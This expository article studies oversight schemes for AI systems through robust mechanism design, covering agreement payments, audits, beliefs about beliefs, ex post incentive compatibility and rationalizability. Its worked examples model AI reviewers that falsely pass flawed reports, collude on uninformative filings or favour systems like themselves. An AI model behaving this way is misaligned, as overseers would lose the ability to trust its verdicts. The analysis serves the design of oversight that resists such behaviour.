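# Robust and rationalizable implementation: oversight guarantees when AI systems' beliefs are unknown

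## What does it mean for an oversight rule to depend on beliefs?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested players to produce the result the designer wants, even when the players know things the designer does not. The usual example is an auction, where the seller does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder and chooses rules under which the bids will reveal enough of that information. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that specifies which messages each player may send and what outcome and rewards follow. A *social choice function* specifies the right outcome in each state of the world, and the designer's problem is to find a mechanism that leads the players to produce that outcome.

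Several proposals for supervising advanced AI work this way. An overseer who cannot check a long proof or a large program line by line can have AI systems inspect it, debate it, or grade one another's inspections, and can reward them by some rule. The right outcome is the correct verdict on the proof or program. Guarantees for these schemes usually describe what happens in *equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard version, each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others actually use, so in effect the players have predicted one another correctly. That may be a lot to assume about two AI systems whose knowledge and abilities nobody fully knows. Robust mechanism design drops the assumption and studies which rules still produce the right outcome.

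AI debate is the best-known scheme of this kind. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge (a human or a weaker AI model) decides which is correct. Experimental results are mixed. Debate can beat "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues its case, when the debaters can see a text that the judge cannot. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no method of pooling AI judges improved their accuracy significantly. These results describe the models and judges tested. A guarantee meant to hold for more capable systems has to come from the game's incentives, so it depends on an assumption about how the debaters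 will play.

### Paying two reviewers to agree

A much smaller game shows how a rule can depend on beliefs. Two AI reviewers, A and B, read a report, and both know whether it is flawed, but the overseer does not. Each reviewer separately files "flawed" or "sound", and each earns 1 if the two filings agree and 0 if they differ. Suppose A thinks B will be honest with probability p. A then expects to earn p by filing honestly and 1 − p by filing falsely, so honesty is A's best choice only if p is at least 1/2.

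The rule does not determine p. If both reviewers expect honesty, both file honestly, and if both expect a false filing, both file falsely. Each earns 1 in either case. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and so is the outcome where both reviewers always file "sound" without looking.

Economists would say that the rule achieves *partial implementation*, which means that some equilibrium gives the right outcome. *Full implementation* requires the right outcome from everything the players might do under the chosen solution concept, which is a criterion for which behaviour to expect, such as Nash equilibrium. The gap between the two also appears outside this toy example. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (2024) notes that undesired equilibria generally exist even in direct mechanisms, the simplest kind, where each player just reports its private information and the designer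 applies the social choice function to the reports.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied the same difficulty in peer grading, where students mark one another's essays and earn rewards that depend on how their marks compare. Students can easily see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical slips, and if they all mark on those, their marks will agree even though nobody has read the essays carefully. Designers had tried to prevent this by making the honest equilibrium the one that rewards every student most. Gao and colleagues proved that this can't be guaranteed if the scheme compares students' reports only with each other and the designer doesn't know how the students' impressions are distributed. When careful reading takes effort, any such scheme will in some settings leave every student better off in a lazy equilibrium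 than in the honest one. The evidence on what people do in practice is mixed, since some experiments that Gao and colleagues cite found truthful reports and another found collusion on uninformative ones.

### Adding an audit

Now let the overseer check some reports. With probability s, a trusted examiner establishes whether the report is flawed and pays R to each reviewer who filed correctly, on top of the payment for agreement. Honesty earns A an average of p + sR, and a false filing still earns 1 − p. Honesty is therefore a best response whenever

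p ≥ (1 − sR)/2.

With s = 0.05 and R = 10, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A can be fairly suspicious of B and remain honest, though a sufficiently pessimistic A will still lie. Once sR exceeds 1, which at s = 0.05 requires a reward above 20, the threshold is below zero and p no longer matters. Honesty is then *strictly dominant*, which means that every alternative is worse whatever the other reviewer does. Unlike the agreement rule, the audited rule with a large enough reward does not depend on the reviewers' beliefs about each other.

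Making the rule independent of beliefs requires a large enough reward, and how large depends on details such as the examiner's accuracy. If the examiner is right only 90% of the time, an honest filing matches the examiner's finding 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, so the reward must exceed 25 instead of 20.

The payment for agreement also does harm here, because it raises the audit reward needed to get reviewers to read. Suppose that reading the report costs a reviewer 0.2, and that half of all reports are flawed. If the audit is the only source of pay, a reviewer who guesses is right half the time, and at s = 0.05 a reward above 8 makes reading worthwhile. With the agreement payment added, a reviewer might expect its partner to file "sound" unread every time. Copying that partner earns an extra 1/2 on average, so the reward now has to exceed 28. Gao and colleagues proved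 a related general result. They compared a hybrid of peer scoring and spot checks with a simpler scheme that pays for agreement with a trusted mark when there is one, and pays a flat amount otherwise. Under a condition that, given mild assumptions, every scheme they knew of satisfied, the simpler scheme makes honest effort dominant with no more checks than the hybrid needs just to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

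### Beliefs about beliefs

The reviewers so far have had no stake in the verdict. Suppose instead that a reviewer may gain a private amount b from filing "sound", perhaps because its training left it inclined to pass work by systems like itself. This b is the reviewer's *payoff type*, the part of a player's private information that affects somebody's preferences over outcomes. ("Somebody's", because in many settings what one player knows bears on what another player wants.)

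Under the rule that rewards only agreement, a reviewer with b = 2 who sees a flawed report files "sound" whatever it expects the other reviewer to do. Even if the other reviewer is certain to be honest, filing "sound" earns 2 and honesty earns 1. A reviewer with b = 0 decides based on what it expects the other to file.

Now suppose neither reviewer has a stake, and A knows this. But B mistakenly puts probability 0.6 on A having a stake of 2, and A knows that too. B expects A to file "sound" with probability at least 0.6, so B files "sound". A predicts this and also files "sound". They pass a bad report, even though neither has a stake in passing it, because of what A believes about B's belief about A. We could add another layer, in which B is not mistaken but A thinks B is, and get the same false verdict.

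A full description of a player therefore includes its payoff type, its beliefs about the others' payoff types, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi found a compact way to write this down in 1967–68, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) recounts. His model of what each player knows and believes is called a *type space*. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, the matching version of Nash equilibrium, each type of each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others' types, and it correctly understands how each of those types plays.

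Most applied work also assumes a *common prior*, meaning that all players start from one shared probability distribution and differ only because they have since learned different things. The assumption is convenient but contested. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey, cites concerns about it as one reason to find the usual justifications of Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory. For AI systems with different training histories, it is hard to say what the shared prior would be.

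The audit can also handle private stakes if the reward is large enough. Honesty is strictly dominant if sR exceeds 1 + b for the largest b that the overseer thinks possible, so with stakes of up to 2 and s = 0.05 the reward must exceed 60. The overseer no longer needs to know anything about the reviewers' beliefs, but still needs a bound on their preferences. The theory also separates beliefs from preferences. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust virtual implementation*, fix the possible payoff types and the players' utility functions, and require a single mechanism to work on every type space that can be built on them. *Robust implementation* in this sense is full implementation that holds for all beliefs and higher-order beliefs about the others' payoff types, but it does not cover preferences that the overseer left out of the model.

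### Not knowing what others know, and not knowing what they will do

In the version with stakes, B did not know A's payoff type, and A did not know what B believed. But in the original version, both reviewers knew the report was flawed, both knew the payments, and each knew that the other knew. A still could not work out p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this strategic uncertainty and distinguishes it from uncertainty about the game and about what the other players are thinking.

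A richer type space does not by itself resolve strategic uncertainty. By convention, a player in a Bayesian game who learns the other players' payoffs also knows which choices those players might rationally make. An overseer who doubts that AI systems can predict each other needs a weaker solution concept than equilibrium.

Rationalizability is the usual candidate. The procedure starts with all of each player's strategies and deletes any that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. Some of the remaining strategies may be best responses only if the others might play deleted strategies, so the procedure deletes those too, and repeats until there are none left to delete. The strategies that survive are *rationalizable*. They are what players might do if they are rational, believe each other to be rational, and so on, even if their beliefs about what the others will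 do are wrong.

Under the plain agreement rule this procedure deletes nothing, since honesty is the best answer to expected honesty and a false filing is the best answer to an expected false filing. Under the audit with sR above 1, it deletes the false filing in the first round. In an intermediate case, the overseer audits only A, with sR above 1, and pays B for agreement alone. The first round deletes A's false filing. If B knows how the overseer pays A and takes A to be rational, B must now expect honesty, so the second round deletes B's false filing. Honesty is then B's only remaining option, but it is not dominant, because B would lie if it expected A to lie. Gao and colleagues describe a similar grading scheme by Luca de Alfaro and coauthors, in which trusted marks discipline the top layer of students and peer scoring disciplines the layers below. The scheme needs every student to know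 which layer they are in.

The two kinds of ignorance are closely connected. Bergemann and Morris use a version of rationalizability that places no restriction on beliefs about the others' payoff types. An action is rationalizable in this sense for a given payoff type exactly when a player of that payoff type could take it in an equilibrium on some type space. So an overseer who wants the right verdict in every equilibrium, whatever the AI systems believe about one another, needs the right verdict from all rationalizable play.

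### Wilson's complaint, and why it now concerns AI

The economist Robert Wilson set out the underlying objection in a 1987 chapter, *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Wilson thought game theory was good at analysing trading rules, which traders plausibly do all know, but weak where it treated other things as common knowledge, such as one trader's probability estimates about another's preferences. He expected the theory to get closer to reality only if economists repeatedly weakened these assumptions. Economists now call this view the Wilson doctrine.

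Many of them take it as a call for "detail-free" rules, which a designer can run without knowing the relevant probabilities. That reading is too weak for oversight, because the outcome of a detail-free rule can still depend on the players' beliefs. Under the agreement rule, for example, the overseer needs no probabilities to compare two filings, yet the outcome depends entirely on p. In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) wrote that the literature "assumes too much common knowledge of the environment among the players and planner", and they began to relax this assumption by allowing richer type spaces. Their later work allows any beliefs at all, a version of the doctrine that they themselves call "rather strong". An overseer often knows something about what the players believe, and other economists have studied intermediate cases in which the designer can rule out some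 beliefs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists this theory among its research priorities. In the "(Robust) Mechanism Design" section of its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda, AISI asks whether Bergemann and Morris's 2005 work can help relax the modelling assumptions in alignment proposals. AISI's main concern there is finding safety mechanisms that hold up when an AI system can take actions nobody anticipated, whereas Bergemann and Morris were concerned with beliefs nobody had specified. But AISI also asks under what assumptions debate protocols fail and which solution concepts suit interactions between AI systems, and both concerns are relevant to those questions.

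AISI also funds some of the work through its Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 and chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in its first round. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total funding at £27 million and names Bergemann, Morris and colleagues among the grantees, for a project on mechanism and information design for alignment and control.

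Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, model AI agents whose preferences and capabilities are unknown, and give each agent a full hierarchy of beliefs about the others. On one reading they offer, an AI system's "preferences" are shorthand for coherent behaviour, so the system need not literally want anything. They say that nobody knows whether present systems reason about beliefs about beliefs, and that future systems might do it better than people. One of their examples scores each agent's report against the others' reports, and it relies on the agents holding distinct beliefs about each other. They treat it as a benchmark and suggest it may motivate mechanisms that depend less on the fine details of such beliefs. They describe robust full implementation as important but leave it for future work.

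## When is honesty an equilibrium whatever the players believe?

With a large enough reward, the audit in the two-reviewer game made honesty each reviewer's best choice, whatever it expected the other to do. An overseer cannot always offer a reward that large. A less demanding goal is a rule under which each player wants to be honest as long as the others are, whatever it believes about what they know or think. Bergemann and Morris worked out in 2005 when this is possible.

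### The theorem

A type space lists the possible types of each player i. Each type has a payoff type θᵢ and a belief, which is a probability distribution over the other players' types. Those types have beliefs of their own, so the distribution also covers beliefs about beliefs. The example where two reviewers with no stake pass a bad report needs three types. Reviewer A has one type with no stake and one with a stake of 2, and both are certain of B's type. Reviewer B has a single type, with no stake, which puts probability 0.6 on A having the stake.

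*An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) credits Harsanyi with the insight that assuming less common knowledge means working with a larger type space. A designer who wants to assume nothing about beliefs therefore needs a rule that works on every type space.

Let f be the social choice function, and let uᵢ(y, θ) be player i's utility from outcome y when the true payoff types are θ. Write θ₋ᵢ for the payoff types of everyone except i. Then f is *ex post incentive compatible* if

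uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), (θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), (θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ))

for every player i, every profile of true types and every misreport θᵢ′. The left side is what i gets by being honest when the others are honest, and the right side is what i gets by claiming to be θᵢ′. A player who learned everyone's type afterwards would never regret having told the truth.

Bergemann and Morris proved that some equilibrium can deliver f on every type space exactly when f satisfies this inequality. The inequality is sufficient because it makes honesty do at least as well as lying for every θ₋ᵢ. A player who does not know θ₋ᵢ averages over its possible values, and honesty does at least as well on average too, whatever the player believes.

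For the other direction, suppose the inequality fails, so that at some profile (θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) player i prefers f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) to f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ). There is a type space in which each of the other players has only one type, with payoff types θ₋ᵢ. Player i has two types, one with payoff type θᵢ and one with θᵢ′, and both are certain that the others' payoff types are θ₋ᵢ. Suppose some mechanism has an equilibrium that delivers f on this type space. In that equilibrium, the type with θᵢ′ sends some message and gets f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ). The type with θᵢ could send the same message and would prefer the result, which contradicts equilibrium.

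The mechanism fails even if the overseer knows the type space and tailors the mechanism to it. The argument also doesn't require player i to be completely certain. The gain from lying is strict, so player i still gains by lying if they put a little weight on other profiles.

### Private and interdependent values

Economists speak of *private values* when each player's utility depends on its own payoff type and nobody else's, as it did for the reviewers with stakes. The inequality then becomes

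uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ).

The others' types now matter to i only through what the others report, whether or not those reports are true. The inequality holds for every possible θ₋ᵢ, so honesty is best for i whatever the others report. So with private values, a rule that sustains honesty on every type space makes honesty a *dominant strategy*.

With *interdependent values*, where one player's information matters to another, the two conditions come apart. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, show this with a public good. In the two-player version, each unit is worth θ₁ + γθ₂ to player 1, and γ measures how much player 2's information matters. Supplying x units costs x²/2. If the players report r₁ and r₂, the designer supplies the efficient amount, (1 + γ)(r₁ + r₂), and charges player 1

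(1 + γ)(γr₁r₂ + r₁²/2).

Player 1's payoff is then proportional to (θ₁ + γθ₂)(r₁ + r₂) − γr₁r₂ − r₁²/2, which is greatest at

r₁ = θ₁ + γ(θ₂ − r₂).

If player 2 is honest, the last term is zero and player 1 should tell the truth, for any γ. If player 2 understates its type, player 1 should overstate its own to compensate. For example, suppose γ = 1/2, θ₁ = 0.4, and player 1 expects player 2 to report 0.4 when its true type is 0.8. Player 1 should then report 0.6. Honesty is therefore ex post incentive compatible for every γ, but dominant only when γ = 0. Two AI systems that have each inspected half of a program are in a similar position if both care whether the whole program works.

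### When several outcomes would do

If an overseer would accept any of several outcomes, the goal is a *social choice correspondence* instead of a social choice function. Bergemann and Morris showed that the equivalence can then fail, because a mechanism can choose among the acceptable outcomes based on the players' beliefs.

Suppose system A knows whether a program is faulty, and system B knows which of two servers is free. If the program is faulty, the overseer will accept either of two patches, one written for each server. If it is sound, the overseer wants it to run unpatched on the free server. A gets 1 if the program runs unpatched on the free server, whether or not it is faulty. A patch gives A 4 if the program is faulty and the patch matches the free server, and 0 otherwise. B also wants a sound program to run on the free server, but if there is a patch, B prefers the one that doesn't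 match the free server (perhaps because B gets the later repair work).

The overseer can let A either choose a patch or declare the program sound, and use B's report only in the second case. If the program is faulty and A thinks the left server is free with probability p, A expects 4p from the left patch and 4(1 − p) from the right one. The larger of these is at least 2, and falsely declaring the program sound earns only 1. A is therefore honest about the fault whatever it believes. B is honest too, since its report matters only when A declares the program sound. The overseer gets an acceptable outcome on every type space.

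But no rule that fixes a patch for each profile of payoff types is ex post incentive compatible. If the rule ever supplied the mismatched patch, A would do better to declare the program sound. So the rule must match the patch to the server, but then B can get the mismatched patch by lying about the server. The mechanism avoids this conflict because the patch depends on A's belief rather than B's report.

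Bergemann and Morris found that the equivalence holds in *separable* environments, where an outcome splits into one common part and a private part for each player. Players care only about the common part and their own private part, and the designer's goal fixes the common part and lets the private parts vary independently. A social choice function always qualifies, because it leaves no part of the outcome open. The other main case is a decision with payments, when utility is linear in money and the designer can set payments of any size.

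Payments illustrate why the separation matters. For each θ₋ᵢ, take a type space on which player i is certain of θ₋ᵢ. If the designer can succeed there, some schedule of payments keeps i honest against θ₋ᵢ. The designer can combine these schedules into one scheme that is ex post incentive compatible for i, and do the same for every other player, because no player cares what another receives. If the budget must balance, this construction can fail, because whatever i receives must come from the others and the players' separate payments may not sum to zero. Bergemann and Morris showed that the equivalence fails in some such settings. A debate in which one system's reward is the other's loss has a balanced budget by design.

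### How often can a rule meet the condition?

The condition is much harder to meet when each player's information has several dimensions. In *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) studied the case where such information also matters to other players, under rules that allow payments but not randomness. They proved that for generic valuations, meaning all but knife-edge cases, only constant social choice functions are ex post incentive compatible, so the overseer would have to choose the same alternative whatever the players know.

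An example shows where the difficulty comes from. Systems A and B have inspected different halves of a program, and the overseer must launch it or hold it back. A has evidence of quality c₁ and a private stake b₁ in a launch, and B has c₂ and b₂. A launch is worth b₁ + c₁ + c₂ to A and b₂ + c₁ + c₂ to B. A's payment can depend on the decision and on B's report. It cannot otherwise depend on A's own report, because A would simply pick the report that brought the same decision on better terms. A therefore wants a launch whenever b₁ + c₁ is above some threshold set by B's report, and the rule can respond to A's information only through that sum. An overseer who wants to launch when c₁ + c₂ is at least 1, ignoring the stakes, cannot do it this way. An A with a large stake and poor evidence behaves just like an A with no stake and good evidence. (An audit can get round this, because it ties pay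 to the program's true quality.)

But the overseer can launch when b₁ + c₁ + b₂ + c₂ is at least 1, by charging A the amount 1 − b₂ and B the amount 1 − b₁ for a launch. Each system then gains from a launch exactly when the total exceeds 1. This works because the valuations are sums, one of the knife-edge cases. In general, A must be indifferent between launching and holding all along the boundary between the two decisions as A's two kinds of information vary, and B must be indifferent along the same boundary as B's vary. Jehiel and colleagues showed that certain rates at which one piece of information offsets another in the players' valuations would then have to be equal, and generic valuations do not satisfy the resulting equations.

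"Generic" here describes the space of mathematically possible valuations, and some of the exceptions are common in practice. If all players want the same outcome in every state, choosing that outcome is ex post incentive compatible however many dimensions their information has. Private goods are another exception. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, pointed out that the impossibility result assumes that for any two outcomes at least two players care which one occurs. A buyer who cares only about its own purchases does not care whether a rival or nobody gets the object. Bikhchandani constructed an auction for this case in which a buyer wins only if its value exceeds a pivotal level, and pays that level, but the seller keeps the object when the two highest values are close. This exception helps little when several AI systems all care about the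 verdict.

Without payments, even one-dimensional information can mean that honesty is an equilibrium whatever the players believe only if the rule ignores their reports. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, consider two agents choosing between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one worth θᵢ + βθⱼ to agent i, where j is the other agent and both types lie between −1 and 1. Suppose β = 1/2 and θ₁ = −0.3. If θ₂ = 0.8, both agents prefer the risky option. If θ₂ = 0.4, agent 1 prefers the safe option and agent 2 still prefers the risky one. If the rule chose differently in these two states, agent 2 would have a reason to lie in the one where it chose the safe option, so the rule must choose the same option in both. Similar pairs of states link all the regions where the agents agree or disagree, so the rule must choose the same option everywhere.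 Feng and colleagues showed that this happens for every β strictly between 0 and 1.

This does not happen when β = 0, where values are private, or when β = 1, where the agents always agree. In both cases the overseer can use the rule of choosing the risky option only when both agents prefer it. Payments help by making values private, since charging agent i an amount βθⱼ when the risky option is chosen leaves it with θᵢ. Feng and colleagues also note exceptions for some problems with finitely many types, for lotteries over three or more alternatives, and for assignment problems where people care only about what they get themselves. An overseer who can adjust AI systems' rewards has something like payments, but one who only counts their votes does not.

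Kunimoto and Serrano (2010) observe that every version of robust implementation requires ex post incentive compatibility, and that violations "do not easily go away". Accepting a looser version would therefore not remove the obstacle.

### Should a cautious overseer ignore beliefs?

The theorem covers an overseer who already knows which outcome is right in each state. Often the overseer instead wants to compare imperfect rules. Economists disagree about whether an overseer who plans for the worst case should then use only rules under which the players' beliefs make no difference.

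Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, separate two requirements that are easily confused: that the designer assume nothing about the players' beliefs, and that the players' choices not depend on those beliefs. They keep only the first, so players may choose differently depending on what they believe.

Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely defended belief-free rules in 2007. In their model, the auctioneer knows how likely each profile of valuations is but not what the bidders believe about one another. The auctioneer therefore judges an auction by its expected revenue under the least favourable beliefs. Under suitable conditions, a dominant-strategy auction is optimal by this standard.

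Börgers and Smith reached a different answer for voting. With three or more alternatives and no limit on preferences, the only dominant-strategy rules that respect unanimous opinion are random dictatorships, where a lottery picks a voter and that voter's favourite wins. They propose a rule that lets the voters choose a compromise if they all agree, and otherwise runs the lottery. Suppose there are two voters, A and B, who are equally likely to be the dictator, and A values alternative x at 1, a compromise c at 0.8 and y at 0. If A thinks that, when B is willing to compromise, B's favourite is x with probability q and y otherwise, the lottery is worth (1 + q)/2 to A. A should therefore accept the compromise if q is below 0.6.

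Since any voter can refuse, this rule has, on every type space, an equilibrium in which each voter expects to do at least as well as under the lottery. On some type spaces, a voter expects to do better. But these expectations can be wrong. Two voters who both favour x may settle for c because each thought the other wanted y. Börgers and Smith proved that every rule other than random dictatorship sometimes leaves somebody worse off when judged by results instead of expectations.

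Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, return to the worst-case standard and generalise Chung and Ely's result. Their designer knows the distribution of some of the players' information but not the rest, such as their beliefs. For each value of the known part, they look for the type whose incentives are hardest to satisfy. If a rule that satisfies these types' incentives also satisfies everyone else's, the population could, in the worst case, consist only of these types, and no rule would then do better than the best one that ignores the unknown part. For a choice between two alternatives without payments, they find that dominant-strategy voting, in particular a generalised form of majority voting, is optimal for a designer who knows nothing about the voters' beliefs.

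This does not contradict Börgers and Smith, who need at least three alternatives and use a different standard. They rank one rule above another if it does at least as well on every type space and better on some. Under the worst-case standard, only performance under the most hostile beliefs counts, so a rule can be optimal even if another rule ties with it there and does better elsewhere. An overseer has reason to give up that better performance if a single wrong verdict would be disastrous, but this is harder to justify for routine checks.

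Börgers and Li, in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, define an intermediate class of rules under which players need beliefs about one another's preferences, and certainty that the others are rational, but no beliefs about beliefs. The class includes every dominant-strategy rule, as well as the scheme that audits only reviewer A and pays B for agreeing with A.

### Dishonest equilibria

Ex post incentive compatibility makes honesty an equilibrium, but there may be others. In a Vickrey auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Chung and Ely (2019) note that extensions of this auction to interdependent values have other equilibria, most of them inefficient.

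Dishonesty can persist even between players who want exactly the same thing. *Robust Implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2003) gives an example in which each of two players in effect knows one binary fact, and the right outcome matches both facts. Each player gets 3 if the outcome matches both, 0 if it matches one and 1 if it matches neither. As under the agreement rule, each player does best to match what it expects of the other. If one player lies, the other gets 1 by lying too and 0 by telling the truth. Both players always lying is therefore an equilibrium on every type space, although it always produces the wrong outcome and gives each player 1 instead of the 3 that honesty would bring.

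With private values and strict incentives, honesty is strictly dominant, so there are no bad equilibria. With interdependent values, an overseer who wants to exclude bad equilibria needs full robust implementation, which also requires that one player's information not affect another's preferences too strongly.

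## When does a rule leave rational players no route to a wrong outcome?

In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris found how strongly one player's information can affect another's preferences before full robust implementation becomes impossible. In a symmetric group of I players, each player's preferences must depend on any other player's information less than 1/(I − 1) times as much as on the player's own. Their test is a deletion procedure like the one for the two reviewers, extended to players who do not know one another's payoff types.

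### Deleting messages

Fix a mechanism, and let g(m) be the outcome it assigns to the messages m. Write Sᵏ(θᵢ) for the messages that survive k rounds of deletion for player i when its payoff type is θᵢ. S⁰(θᵢ) contains all of i's messages. A message mᵢ is in Sᵏ⁺¹(θᵢ) if there is a belief λ, a probability distribution over the other players' payoff types and messages, such that

1. λ gives positive probability only to cases where each other player j, with payoff type θⱼ, sends a message in Sᵏ(θⱼ), and
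2. mᵢ maximises the expected value of uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ), (θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)) under λ.

The rationalizable messages S(θᵢ) are those that survive every round. A mechanism robustly implements f if g(m) = f(θ) whenever each player sends a message that is rationalizable for its true type. Condition 1 restricts only what player i thinks each type of the other players might send, not which types i thinks they have.

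The messages that survive deletion are exactly those that players send in some equilibrium on some type space. The proof that equilibrium messages survive is short. In an equilibrium, every message that a type sends is a best reply to messages that other types send. The first round therefore cannot delete any equilibrium message, so the second cannot either, and so on.

For the other half, Bergemann and Morris build a type space out of the surviving messages. For each payoff type θᵢ and each message mᵢ in S(θᵢ), they create one type, labelled (θᵢ, mᵢ). Its belief about the other players' labels is the λ that made mᵢ a best reply. If every type sends the message in its label, every type is playing a best reply, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

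Under the plain agreement rule, for instance, reviewer A might file falsely because it expects B to file falsely. The construction gives each reviewer an "honest" type and a "false" type with identical payoffs, and A's false type is certain that it faces B's false type. Equilibrium requires players to know what each type does but doesn't restrict which types exist, so a wrong prediction about behaviour can always be modelled as a wrong belief about types.

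The equivalence holds only for reasonably well-behaved mechanisms, such as those with finitely many messages. Older work on implementation often used "integer games", in which the player who names the highest number gets its preferred outcome and a best reply may not exist. Kunimoto and Saran (2021) found that when such mechanisms are allowed, implementation in all equilibria and implementation in all rationalizable strategies require different conditions.

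### The public good with more players

The two-player public good had the best reply r₁ = θ₁ + γ(θ₂ − r₂). With I players, a unit is worth θᵢ + γΣθⱼ to player i, where the sum runs over the other players and all types lie between 0 and 1. The efficient rule, with payments of the same kind as before, gives the best reply

rᵢ = θᵢ + γΣ(θⱼ − rⱼ).

As in the two-player case, i offsets the others' misreports, now by γ times their total.

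Before any deletion, each of the others might misreport by as much as 1, for a total of I − 1. Player i's best reply is then within γ(I − 1) of the truth, and the first round deletes every report further away. In the second round, i expects each of the others to be within γ(I − 1) of the truth, so i's own misreport is at most (γ(I − 1))². After k rounds the bound is

(γ(I − 1))ᵏ.

With three players and γ = 0.2, the bound falls to 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and then 0.026, so it is below 0.05 after four rounds. With γ = 0.4 this takes 14 rounds, and with γ = 0.475 it takes 59. With γ = 0.5 the bound stays at 1 and the procedure never deletes anything.

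Each round assumes one more layer of belief in the others' rationality. The theorem assumes all of these layers, so its guarantee is the same at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.475. An overseer who doubts that AI systems reason through dozens of layers would want to keep γ well below the threshold.

### Why a more elaborate mechanism doesn't help

In the example the players only report their types. Bergemann and Morris proved that once γ reaches 1/(I − 1), an overseer cannot do better here by allowing richer messages, such as accusations or bets on what the others will say. Earlier work on full implementation relied on such messages.

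Take two players and γ = 1, so that each unit of the public good is worth θ₁ + θ₂ to both. Suppose a player of type x is certain that the other's type is 1 − x. A unit is then worth x + (1 − x) = 1 to this player, so a player of type 0.2 and a player of type 0.9 have the same preferences over amounts of the public good and payments.

Suppose that, in any finite mechanism, each player has some message that has survived k rounds for all of its types. Each type x of player 1 can believe that player 2 has type 1 − x and will send that message. All types of player 1 then share a best reply, which survives round k + 1 for all of them, and the same holds for player 2. Every message is available to every type before the first round, so by induction each player has a message that is rationalizable for all of its types. When both players send these messages, the outcome is the same in every state,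 so the mechanism can robustly implement only constant social choice functions.

*Informationally Robust Implementation* (Morris, 2017) describes the problem as a *pooling* equilibrium, in which all of a player's types behave alike. Every mechanism has such an equilibrium on the type space where all players hold these beliefs.

With more players, a player of type x needs to expect each of the others' types to be

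1/2 + (1/2 − x)/(γ(I − 1)).

This lies between 0 and 1 for every x only if γ(I − 1) is at least 1. With three players and γ = 0.4, a player of type 0 would have to expect types of 1.125, above the maximum of 1. The beliefs that defeat every mechanism therefore become possible at the same threshold where deletion in the simple reporting game stalls.

Above the threshold, players of different types can value a unit equally without being certain of the others' types. With three players and γ = 0.6, a unit is worth 1.1 both to a player of type 0 who expects the others' types to average 11/12 and to a player of type 1 who expects them to average 1/12.

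However, these beliefs cannot all be right, and no common prior could produce them. If every type is either 0 or 1, each of the three players thinks that each of the others has the opposite type with probability 11/12, but at least two of the three must have the same type. Bergemann and Morris (2008), in *The role of the common prior in robust implementation*, found that when γ is positive, the conditions are much weaker if the players share a prior. For γ between 0 and 1, every equilibrium on every common-prior type space gives the right outcome, even when γ exceeds 1/(I − 1). When γ is negative, one player's overstatement encourages the others to overstate too, and a common prior makes no difference.

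Accepting a mechanism that gives the right outcome with probability close to 1 does not help either. In a similar example with a private good, Bergemann and Morris proved that once γ reaches 1/(I − 1), no mechanism can achieve even this, unless the overseer wants the same outcome in every state.

Letting the players move in turn may help in some settings. Müller (2018), in *Robust Implementation in Weakly Perfect Bayesian Strategies*, found that such dynamic mechanisms require a weaker condition than mechanisms with simultaneous messages do. Debaters usually speak in turn, so the impossibility result doesn't automatically apply to debate.

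### The general condition

In the public good example, player i's preferences depend on the players' information only through one number, hᵢ(θ) = θᵢ + γΣθⱼ. Bergemann and Morris prove their main theorems for settings with such an *aggregator*, which must increase with i's own type. They also assume *single crossing*, meaning that i's preference between any two outcomes switches at most once as the aggregate rises.

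Let β describe a pattern of possible misreports, so that βᵢ(θᵢ) is the set of types that player i might claim to be when its true type is θᵢ. The truth is always one of them. The *contraction property* requires that for every β other than universal honesty, there is some player i, some true type θᵢ and some false report θᵢ′ in βᵢ(θᵢ) for which

θᵢ − θᵢ′ and hᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − hᵢ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ′)

have the same sign, whatever the others' true types θ₋ᵢ are and whichever reports θ₋ᵢ′ they might make under β. If i is understating its type, for example, the reports as a whole must also understate the aggregate that i cares about, and no combination of lies by the others can make up the difference.

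The contraction property is sufficient when combined with a strict form of ex post incentive compatibility, in which honesty is strictly better than any lie. Suppose some lies remain when the procedure has finished. By the contraction property, there is then a player i who might still understate its type (the argument for overstating is the same). If i's type really were slightly higher than its report, strict incentives would make i prefer the outcome from reporting that higher type. By single crossing, that outcome is also better at every higher aggregate, and the true aggregate is higher whatever the others do. So i always gains by moving its report slightly towards the truth, which means the lie is never a best reply and could not have survived the procedure.

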